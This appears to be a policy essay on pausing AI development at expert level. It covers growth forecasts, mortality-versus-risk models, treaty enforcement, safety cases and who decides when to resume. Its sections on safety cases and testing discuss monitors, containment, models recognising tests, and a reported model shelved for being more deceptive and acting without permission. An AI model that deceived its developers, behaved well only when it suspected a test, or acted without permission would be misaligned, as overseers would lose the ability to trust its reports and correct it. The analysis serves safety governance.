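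Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The second figure is hard to believe. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would expand only 3.4-fold in that time. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans would take $544 trillion a year, about 18 times what the United States produced in 2025. The scenario ties the dividend to the supply of compute and adjusts it for extreme falls in prices, which may account for the gap, but the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to what people could buy.

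McCluskey, who largely supports the plan, expects growth of 30–60% a year. He thinks the scenario's limits on robots would slow the economy more than its creators expect. Even 30% is about twice the growth of China's best years and far more than most forecasters expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the same study's forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050 if AI improves extremely fast by 2030.

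| Forecast | Growth a year | Size of the economy after five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 85% | 22 times larger |
| McCluskey, upper end | 60% | 10 times larger |
| McCluskey, lower end | 30% | 3.7 times larger |
| Survey, if AI improves very fast | 3.5% | 1.2 times larger |
| Survey, median | 2.5% | 1.1 times larger |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did not ask about a pause, and its respondents may have underestimated AI progress. Economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI can do five-day coding tasks by 2030, but Mythos Preview's time horizon was already at least two working days in early 2026. Even so, respondents who imagined much better AI still expected modest growth, so they mainly doubted how much AI would raise growth, not how capable it would become.

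*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) cites published forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether machines will be able to build more machines without people. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that growth rises dramatically if they can, because more workers can then be manufactured like any other product. Automating research alone may not have this effect. Plan A assumes that robots and factories reproduce themselves. In the survey's fast scenario, 55% of adults are still in the labour force, so machines have evidently not taken over most work.

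If the economists are right, a pause would feel much more ordinary than Plan A, and no government could afford the promised dividend. Waiting wouldn't necessarily sacrifice more, because building permits, mines and slow experiments would also hold back a superintelligence unless it was clever enough to get round them. A pause would sacrifice the most growth if superintelligence could remove these obstacles but expert-level AI couldn't.

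### Unused capacity in existing AI

People could also keep getting more out of AI that had stopped improving, which Irving calls a "product overhang". He thinks people have hardly begun to adapt their work to what the models of mid-2026 can do, and would keep finding better uses for them even if training stopped for ten years. Semafor made the same point about growth in its coverage of Plan A, but added that the world would need more data centres to get the full benefit.

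Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two, so firms could use the same AI for many tasks where it is too expensive now. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a leading model at once.

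Some of that fall in price comes from new models that do the same work with less computing. A pause at expert level would let developers keep training such models as long as the models stayed below that level. A treaty that also froze algorithms or data centres would prevent much of the saving.

A weakness of the claim, which Reed raised with Irving, is that the gains are not yet obvious in growth statistics. Irving answered by citing his own experience and the wide use of AI for programming. This is reasonable evidence that people are still learning, but we can't tell from it whether the result will be 1% of extra growth or 10%.

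*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* opposes a pause, arguing that if AI comes to drive nearly all growth, stopping it would be like stopping technology itself, and a pause today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is a fairly good argument against an early pause that also limits the use of AI. During a pause at expert level, people would continue to deploy existing AI, the equivalent of building power stations and wiring houses, and would give up only more capable AI.

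### What investors would lose

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), McCluskey predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any regulation of AI. Rates rise when people expect fast growth, because borrowers will pay more for money they can invest profitably. He expects a pause to do little harm to robotics, because AI is already nearly capable enough for it and robotics would face less competition for resources if training stopped.

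The difference of four percentage points suggests a large loss of expected growth, but bondholders would gain from the lower rate. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $51 today at 7% and $35 at 11%. McCluskey describes his no-regulation figures as a guess about what markets would predict in 2028, and his pause starts well before AI reaches expert level, so his numbers are only a rough guide to the cost of a pause at that level. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that he treats the stock market as if it were the economy, when money that leaves AI companies goes into the next-best investment and still pays for something useful.

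A pause would make AI companies worth less. Suppose that half of a company's value comes from profits it expects to make with superintelligence, and that investors discount future profits at 11% a year. Delaying those profits by five years would cut the company's value by about 20%, while a permanent ban would cut it by 50%. People whose pensions are invested in these companies would bear part of the loss.

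Plan A's openness rules might cost the companies more than the delay, because in the scenario rival firms sell very similar AI at low prices. Shareholders lose a great deal, but customers gain much of what they lose, so not all of the loss is a cost to society. Chipmakers would have more customers than ever under Plan A but would lose most of them under a treaty that banned new data centres. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics already understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of Nvidia's US-generated income, so a sudden end to chip buying could hurt the whole country.

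### Lives lost while waiting

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, every year of waiting has a terrible price, though building it too soon might kill everyone. For people alive today, the two dangers balance when

$$\Delta = \frac{m(1-p)}{1-m}$$

Here *m* is the share of people who die in a year, *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and *Δ* is how much a year's delay must lower that chance to avoid a net loss of life. If *m* is 0.7% and *p* is 20%, *Δ* is about 0.6 percentage points, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if safety research lowers the risk from 20% to below 19.4%.

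The calculation assumes that superintelligence ends all deaths as soon as it arrives, that a catastrophe kills everyone, and that nothing else changes during the year. It treats every death as equally bad and ignores anyone not yet born. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, using invented numbers.

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in risk needed from a year's wait |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points |
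| The risk now is 80% | 0.14 points |
| Expert-level AI already prevents half of all deaths | 0.3 points |
| Superintelligence gives people who would have died 15 more years, while a catastrophe costs each person 40 | 0.2 points |
| Each year of waiting carries a 0.5% chance of some other disaster that kills everyone | 1.0 points |
| 100 billion future people count as much as those alive now | 0.04 points |

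Counting future people makes the biggest difference, because a catastrophe would prevent them all from existing, while a year's delay would barely affect them. Medical progress during the pause also reduces the harm of waiting, which weakens one of the main reasons to end the pause.

Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe from at least 50% to about 15%. Over ten years, that is at least 3.5 percentage points a year, ten times what this formula requires at a starting risk of 50%. But for someone who puts the present risk at 2%, each year of waiting would have to remove about a third of that 2%, so even perfect research could not justify waiting three years for the sake of people alive now.

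### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

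Waiting is a third option, and Bostrom's next model includes it. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

where *p₀* is the risk at the start and *r* is how fast research reduces it. The death rate is *m₀* before superintelligence and *m₁* after it. If the expression in brackets is less than one, the best choice is to launch immediately.

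Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5% a year because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.7% of people die each year, since most are far from old age. His model therefore overstates the deaths a short pause would cause by a factor of more than three. That 0.7% rate will rise as people alive now get older, so the last column below uses a constant 1% as a rough correction.

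| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Best wait if 1% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |

With a starting risk of 20% and slow safety progress, a more realistic death rate lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eight years. The change affects Bostrom's broader finding less. People alive now still gain little or nothing by waiting if the risk is low, and a few years are enough if research is quick.

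His more detailed model is closer to a pause at expert level, because developers reach AGI but wait before deploying it fully. Safety research goes very well for a few months, because researchers have the real system to study, and then slows down. In one version, where AGI is available immediately, a starting risk of 20% or 50% justifies a pause of about 16 months, and a risk of 80% justifies just over six years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take their time before deploying it fully.

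This supports a late pause, but a much shorter one than Plan A's, largely because he assumes that the big safety gains come in the first 16 months. Kokotajlo's group expects the biggest gains later, because expert-level AIs would spend those months becoming trustworthy enough to do the main research.

Bostrom also tests what happens if the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI arrives, though he doubts that medicine would improve so quickly. With a 50% risk, the best pause in the same version grows from 16 months to about six years, or about 15 years if people care more about the distant future. If near-AGI systems instead doubled the death rate, by making war or bioweapons easier, a 20% risk would justify a pause of only about seven months.

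### Whose lives count

The best date to end a pause differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors a shorter pause. A dividend that made poor people comfortable would weaken this argument, but Plan A would pay foreigners less than Americans, and many of the world's poorest people might have to wait longest for relief.

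Private interests may also distort the decision. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher one. An elderly head of government might be tempted to gamble with everyone else's life. Bostrom also worries about the opposite, that if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, each generation of leaders might postpone the launch again.

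The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for going faster "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is old enough to gain from it. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online feared that people would quote its calculation to support acceleration, even though it leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem. Ordinary people also care about their children and whether the world will go on after they die. Bostrom accepts that other considerations matter and warns against choosing a date from his numbers alone. His paper is best read as an estimate of one harm that supporters of a long pause often leave out, the loss of people who would die waiting.

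### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. In his 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends mainly on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives.

In a simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI gains them 10% of a year's consumption, against an expected loss worth 6%. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

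If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they reach that point after 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra income falls faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, they might stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Economists have reasonable arguments for either assumption, so a government cannot determine from the model how much risk to take.

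It does imply that the richer expert-level AI makes people, the less reason they have to risk their lives for still more wealth. On the milder assumption, people who had become 200 times richer, as in Plan A, would value a year of life at about 11 times their consumption, and would refuse the gamble that people today would accept.

Jones finds that people should accept far more risk from AI if it also lowers the death rate. A rich world where people still died of old age might therefore have good reason to want superintelligence, but that reason would be much weaker if expert-level AI had already cured most diseases.

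### Surveillance and control

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could damage freedom. Governments would need strong powers of control to enforce it, and those powers might push the world towards totalitarianism. If they exempted national security, research would move to the military, with less public oversight and more danger of an AI-assisted coup. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban, especially under a global treaty that stopped development everywhere.

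Supporters reply that inspectors would monitor data centres but not private life, including customers' conversations with AI. Under Plan A, both sides would also inspect each other's government projects, so there would be no military exemption under which research could continue. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training requires very large data centres.

Alexander accepts that once technology improves enough for a university's computers to train a dangerous AI, preventing this might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of the economy. He would rather finish the pause before then. Plan A also restricts more than training, since governments would monitor the special industrial zones and limit how many robots anyone can build. Anyone who wanted to open an automated factory would need a permit, though ordinary citizens might never notice a chip inspector.

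Permits could entrench the companies and owners who already have them. In the scenario, a permit to build one robot costs about $200,000. Kokotajlo answers that published research would spread AI more widely than a race would. That would probably weaken the present AI companies, but it would do less to stop rich industrial firms from buying up permits, so governments would have to watch who bought them.

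### An advantage for China

Davidson, writing on Forethought, worries that Plan A would help China catch up in both compute and algorithms. If the treaty collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would start the new race from a much stronger position than it has now. Even if they did destroy them and this restored America's lead in compute, China would keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology it had gained. It could also rebuild quickly, since it has more industry than America.

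He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably put the whole world under one dictator, which he calls the worst possible outcome for the concentration of power. This is a serious risk for everyone, not only Americans. But an American victory could also concentrate power dangerously. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in a race, one to three companies could take all the jobs and choose the AIs' values in private. Anyone who controlled a superintelligent robot army would eventually need little support from voters.

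Davidson thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. He would like versions that keep the current balance of power. But China has no obvious reason to sign such a version, because the chance to catch up is a large part of what Plan A offers it.

### Losing work and the power that comes with it

A pause at expert level would keep AI for years at a point where it can do nearly every job. A dividend could replace people's wages, but not the bargaining power that workers have because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. Kokotajlo fears that governments would care less about citizens who had become "just mouths to feed". In Plan A's scenario, people have only their votes and laws to protect them during this period.

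The survey suggests that even a much milder change would be difficult. In its fast scenario, there are about ten million fewer jobs in 2050, and the richest tenth own 80% of American wealth, the largest share since 1939. Economists expected retraining to bring roughly 2.76 million people back into the labour force. That might help if ten million jobs were missing, but it would do little if only 8% of people worked.

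Racing to superintelligence would not save these jobs, since superintelligence could do them too. A race would also give people less time to secure rights to income and property before they lost their economic power. So unemployment is a strong argument for stopping below expert level, but only a weak one for going straight past it. The best response is to enact the dividend and its legal protections while most people still have jobs. Kokotajlo's plan starts the payments in the early 2030s, but any later government could cut them.

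### Wars, pandemics and misuse

Other dangers would continue during a pause, and expert-level AI might make some of them worse. Kokotajlo thinks society can manage most misuse by criminals and small groups, but he makes an exception for bioweapons because attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders. A pause would leave expert-level models in wide use for years, so careful suppliers would matter as much as the treaty.

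Uneven growth could also lead to war. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, and the United States could easily crush China. The monitored industrial zones are meant to prevent such uneven growth as well as secret weapons work. A race would probably shift the balance of power even faster. During a pause, the officials running it together would at least be in regular contact if a crisis occurred.

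Aligned superintelligence might prevent wars and pandemics, so delaying it is a loss even to people who don't count deaths from old age. For most disasters, that loss is small compared with ordinary mortality. A 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would add expected deaths of 0.1% of humanity a year, about a seventh of the deaths that happen anyway. The loss is much larger if a disaster could end humanity. If 100 billion future people count, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI about triples the expected loss from waiting. Alexander thinks the risk from AI would fall during a long delay while these other risks rose, until waiting became the more dangerous choice. He guesses this would take decades, though not centuries.

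## Deciding when to resume

Because every year of waiting has drawbacks, a pause needs a rule for ending it. Supporters of pauses mostly propose a condition rather than a date. Their conditions differ in how much evidence developers would need and whom developers would have to convince, and at least one may be impossible to meet.

### The published conditions

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the global pause he would choose if everyone shared his views. Developers would resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before going beyond that. He thought this cycle might last for decades. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly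 agree that it will be safe and controllable. The campaign group PauseAI asks for provable safety. MIRI would maintain a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that resuming would not lead to catastrophe.

The companies have begun to set conditions too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the reward-based stage of training) continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now it asks for something weaker.

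| Proposal | What developers must show | Whom they must convince | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The next small step carries negligible risk | A global regulator, in his ideal version | Plausibly, if the steps are small |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence will be safe and controllable | Most of the relevant scientists, and the public | Only if few scientists dissent |
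| PauseAI | Proof of safety | Governments | Probably not with today's neural networks |
| MIRI | Justified confidence that resuming will not cause a catastrophe | Researchers and the treaty's members | Perhaps, after decades |
| Plan A | A safety case for each rise in the limit, and near certainty about alignment before the hand-over | The governments in the treaty, with most of the evidence public | Yes, by about 2040 in the scenario |
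| OpenAI | Documented safeguards for the next training run | Its own senior staff | Yes, and OpenAI says it now uses safety cases |

These conditions are hard to rank by strictness because they apply to different decisions. OpenAI's covers one training run at a time, while the Statement's covers the development of superintelligence. A company could document every run to OpenAI's standard and still build superintelligence without scientific consensus or public support.

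The word "negligible" is also a problem, because small risks add up. If each small step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, fifty steps carry a total risk of about 5%. Karnofsky's condition therefore needs to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step.

PauseAI's condition, a proof of safety, is the clearest in principle, but it requires a mathematical definition of safe conduct, and nobody has one that covers everything a superintelligence might do. Even a correct proof would guarantee safety only if its assumptions about the world were true. Some version of this condition might become achievable if researchers replaced neural networks with the more mathematical kind of AI that Alexander hopes for, but otherwise it amounts to a permanent ban.

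Plan A's standard is higher for superintelligence than for the hand-over. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says it requires an alignment plan that would provably work on a superintelligence, and that if the trusted AIs want until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

Two proposals from 30 November 2026 come close to setting conditions for resuming, though neither company is calling for a long pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would be raised as safety methods and human abilities improve. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This condition is stronger than most because solving alignment alone would not satisfy it. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the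 model.

The same day, Amodei wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If no company could make those improvements, all of them would have to stop, which would amount to a pause. He may differ from pause supporters mainly on the burden of proof. Under his law, training would normally continue until a regulator found that a model fell short, whereas under a pause it would stay stopped until somebody showed that continuing was safe. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be.

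### What a safety case would contain

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is based on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did.

Anyone making a case for going above expert level would first have to state what the case covers, including the model, its training compute, the data centres where it will run and the work it will do there. A case for using a model to design medicines in one sealed building would do little to justify letting it run an army.

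The developer would then divide "safe enough" into smaller claims that evidence could support or refute. One of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI, Apollo Research, has published a list of this kind, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not give the model a reason to do so.
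- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- No model has tried it while staff were using it.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, monitors could detect the reasoning.

The case would also have to cover what happens if these claims are wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The case itself can also fail, for instance if somebody finds a new security hole. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run if the case fails.

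Plan A relies on containment at expert level. Alexander describes data connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and guards who search people for USB drives. AIs from rival companies and countries would watch everything the model did and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers would also build a few misaligned AIs, under extreme precautions, to measure how well they could hack or manipulate people.

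Since none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, the developer must change the main argument of its safety case just as the pause ends. At expert level, the developer can argue that an AI with bad goals couldn't do much harm, but well above that level it has to argue that the AI does not have bad goals, which is much harder to test.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

A developer trying to establish Apollo's claims for a model that did not exist yet could not test the model or observe how it behaved with staff. The developer could inspect the training data in advance and show that monitors catch bad reasoning in the current model. But it would have to assume that the stronger model would learn similar things from similar data and would still reason in a way that monitors could read. This is the weakest step in any case for going above expert level, because it uses evidence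 from one system to draw a conclusion about another.

Even a small step can go wrong. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The older model had come out less than a month before. A safety case that relied on its conduct would have been wrong about its immediate successor. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model, which is reassuring for ordinary releases but less so for a model that might be dangerous to train at all.

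New abilities are also hard to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki tracks progress by log-perplexity (lower is better). GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance that this would happen at that score. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A safety case for such a model would have to limit the harm from abilities that its writers could not predict.

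Developers could make the inference more reliable by writing down, before each training run, how they expect the new model to behave. If they were repeatedly right, outsiders would have some reason to trust the next prediction. But this record would cover only models that people could still correct, and the most important step might be the one to the first model that they couldn't correct.

### The limits of testing

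Even when the model exists, testing can only rule out fairly common failures. Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent trials without doing anything dangerous. If its true chance of failure in each trial is *x*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest *x* that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-x)^{3000} = 0.05$$

so *x* is about 0.1%. This is the 95% upper bound, and for large numbers of trials it is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

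If a million copies each met one comparable situation a day, they could fail a thousand times a day and still be within the test's bound of one failure in a thousand. To lower the bound to one in a billion, researchers would need three billion clean trials. Expert-level AIs might be able to run that many, but the trials would also have to be independent, and three billion variations on a few hundred scenarios would be much weaker evidence than that many independent trials.

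The same calculation applies to predictions about new models. If developers had correctly predicted the conduct of ten new models in a row, the 95% upper bound on the chance of being wrong about the eleventh would still be about 26%. The bound would be higher if the eleventh were a bigger step than the others.

All these bounds assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects later ones to recognise both tests and training more often. If a model recognised nine tests out of ten and always behaved well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 trials would be informative, and the bound would rise to 1%. If it recognised every test, the trials would give no bound, and the testers would not know which case applied.

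The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a rate at which further work must stop. This rule is sensible, but a developer under pressure might meet it by training the model not to mention that it suspects a test. Records of ordinary use are harder to fake in this way because the work is real. However, a patient AI that expected more power after the hand-over could behave well in ordinary use too.

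For these reasons, a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A safety case for superintelligence would also need some understanding of why the model behaves as it does, from studying its inner workings or from theory, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

### When another year is worth it

Better evidence takes time, and a pause may collapse before researchers have it. The parties therefore have to compare resuming now with waiting another year. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if development resumes now, and *p′* the risk if it resumes in a year. Let *h* be the chance that the pause collapses into a race during that year, and *q* the risk of catastrophe in that race. Let *c* be the other losses from a year's delay, measured in the same units as the risks. These are mainly the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented.

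If the parties wait, the pause either holds, and they face *p′*, or collapses, and they face *q*. The expected loss from waiting is

$$(1-h)\,p' + hq + c$$

They should wait if this is less than *p*, which is the same as

$$p - p' > h(q - p') + c$$

The left side is the gain from a year of safety research, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting. Suppose that *p* is 10%, *p′* is 8%, *h* is 5%, *q* is 40% and *c* is 0.3%. The gain is then 2 percentage points. The risk of a collapse contributes a loss of 1.6 points, which is 5% of the 32-point difference between *q* and *p′*, and the other losses bring the total to 1.9. The gain is slightly larger than the loss, so the parties should wait.

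About a year later, the risk is 8%, and another year of research would lower it to 7%. Waiting that year would gain 1 point and lose 1.95, so they should resume. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions, which are also invented.

| Assumptions | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 10% to 8% | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | Wait |
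| Risk falls from 8% to 7% | 1.0 points | 1.95 points | Resume |
| 10% to 8%, but the pause has a 10% chance of collapsing | 2.0 points | 3.5 points | Resume |
| 8% to 7%, but a race carries a risk of only 15% | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | Wait |
| 50% to 45%, and a race carries a risk of 70% | 5.0 points | 1.55 points | Wait |
| 2% to 1.7%, and a race carries a risk of 10% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | Resume |

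In the first row, the parties should wait only if a year of research brings the risk below 8.1%. No test or safety case could distinguish a risk of 8.1% from one of 8.2%. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about than for choosing a date.

They disagree about nearly all of them. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause human extinction at about 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody can observe the present risk or how quickly research lowers it. The researchers doing that work are best placed to estimate how quickly the risk is falling, but they may want to show progress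 or to keep their funding.

The chance of a collapse is also hard to estimate. Alexander's examples of arms control range from the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, to the START treaties, which lasted about three decades. Very roughly, these suggest a yearly chance of collapse of around 40% or 3%. The danger of the race afterwards depends on the overhang and on whether governments would really destroy each other's data centres. People who give great weight to future generations would put the other losses close to zero.

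The rule also covers only the next year, which can be a serious mistake if the main alignment work comes late in the pause, as Kokotajlo expects. Suppose that the risk would fall from 8% to 7% in the first year but to 3% in the second. Under the one-year rule, the government would resume immediately, at 8% risk. Waiting both years would be better, with an expected loss of about 7.2%, including the chance that the pause collapses in either year. A government that expected a breakthrough would therefore have good reason to continue the pause after a year of little progress. However, any research programme could claim that its breakthrough was two years away.

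### Who would decide

The companies know most about their models and could act fastest. One account describes how OpenAI would decide whether to resume. After the team responsible for a training run has written its safety case, another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws, and the team must reply. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

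These are better checks than most companies have, and OpenAI has made real sacrifices for caution by pausing training and shelving a model. But everyone with a veto works for the company. The outside assessors can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential evidence. thezvi points out that they have less than the "employee-level" access Altman promised in September. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, has since left, complaining that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care.

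Competition also limits how long a company can wait. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might help them coordinate.

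A regulator would have less reason to hurry. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, describes one that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, modeled on the agency that certifies American aircraft. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would examine the models, and the agency could block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk. But aviation regulators can test the aircraft they certify and have studied a century of crashes. A regulator deciding whether people may build the first superintelligence would have no comparable record, and would probably have to borrow its experts from the companies.

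A national regulator also could not decide for other countries. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and perhaps an agreed limit on how fast AI could improve each year. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments would do.

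Treaty members could each have a veto. Suppose that each member has a 90% chance of approving a sound safety case and a 30% chance of approving an unsound one, and that they judge independently. Two members would approve 81% of the sound cases and 9% of the unsound ones. Five members would approve almost no unsound cases, but they would also reject 41% of the sound ones. Twenty would reject 88% of the sound ones. In reality the members would read the same evidence and make many of the same mistakes, so extra vetoes would add less safety than this suggests. A member might also use its veto to extract concessions on trade.

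The public has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since everyone would bear it. OpenAI itself says society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Voters can decide whether a 7% risk is worth taking for a cure for ageing, even if they can't judge whether a data centre's containment works. Some of their representatives have already decided against superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, which would mean no safety case could be good enough.

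Under Plan A, AIs eventually decide when to resume. At the hand-over, trusted AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy, so a president could still set taxes but could not launch missiles for no reason. Alexander argues that most of the dangers of waiting come from people, who break treaties and start wars. If aligned AIs could prevent this, the chance of a collapse would fall sharply. In the second row of the table above, a fall from 5% a year to 0.1% reduces the loss from waiting from 1.95 points to about 0.3, which makes waiting the better choice.

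Handing this decision to AIs works only if they deserve the trust. Critics reply that an AI fit to decide when superintelligence is safe must already be able to tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good, and to make successors that stay aligned as they grow more capable. Those are the hardest parts of the original problem, so people might have to solve most of what they hoped the AIs would solve before they could trust them with the decision. The hand-over would also be very hard to reverse, so it needs a safety case at least as strong as the one for a more capable model.

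### Weak approval and impossible standards

Whoever decides could approve a flawed case for resuming because they are under pressure to end the pause. Companies want new products, and a government may fear that its rival is about to resume. Karnofsky worried in 2023 that a pause might end because of protective measures that looked good but were insufficient, and be followed by very fast progress.

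Repeated applications would make reviewers more likely to approve a dangerous system. Suppose a fifth of the systems that developers submit are dangerous, and that reviewers reject 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. About 5% of the systems they approve will be dangerous. If developers can submit each rejected system twice more without changing anything, and the reviewers start afresh each time, the share rises to about 11%. Reviewers should therefore publish their rejections, and a developer that tries again should have to show what has changed.

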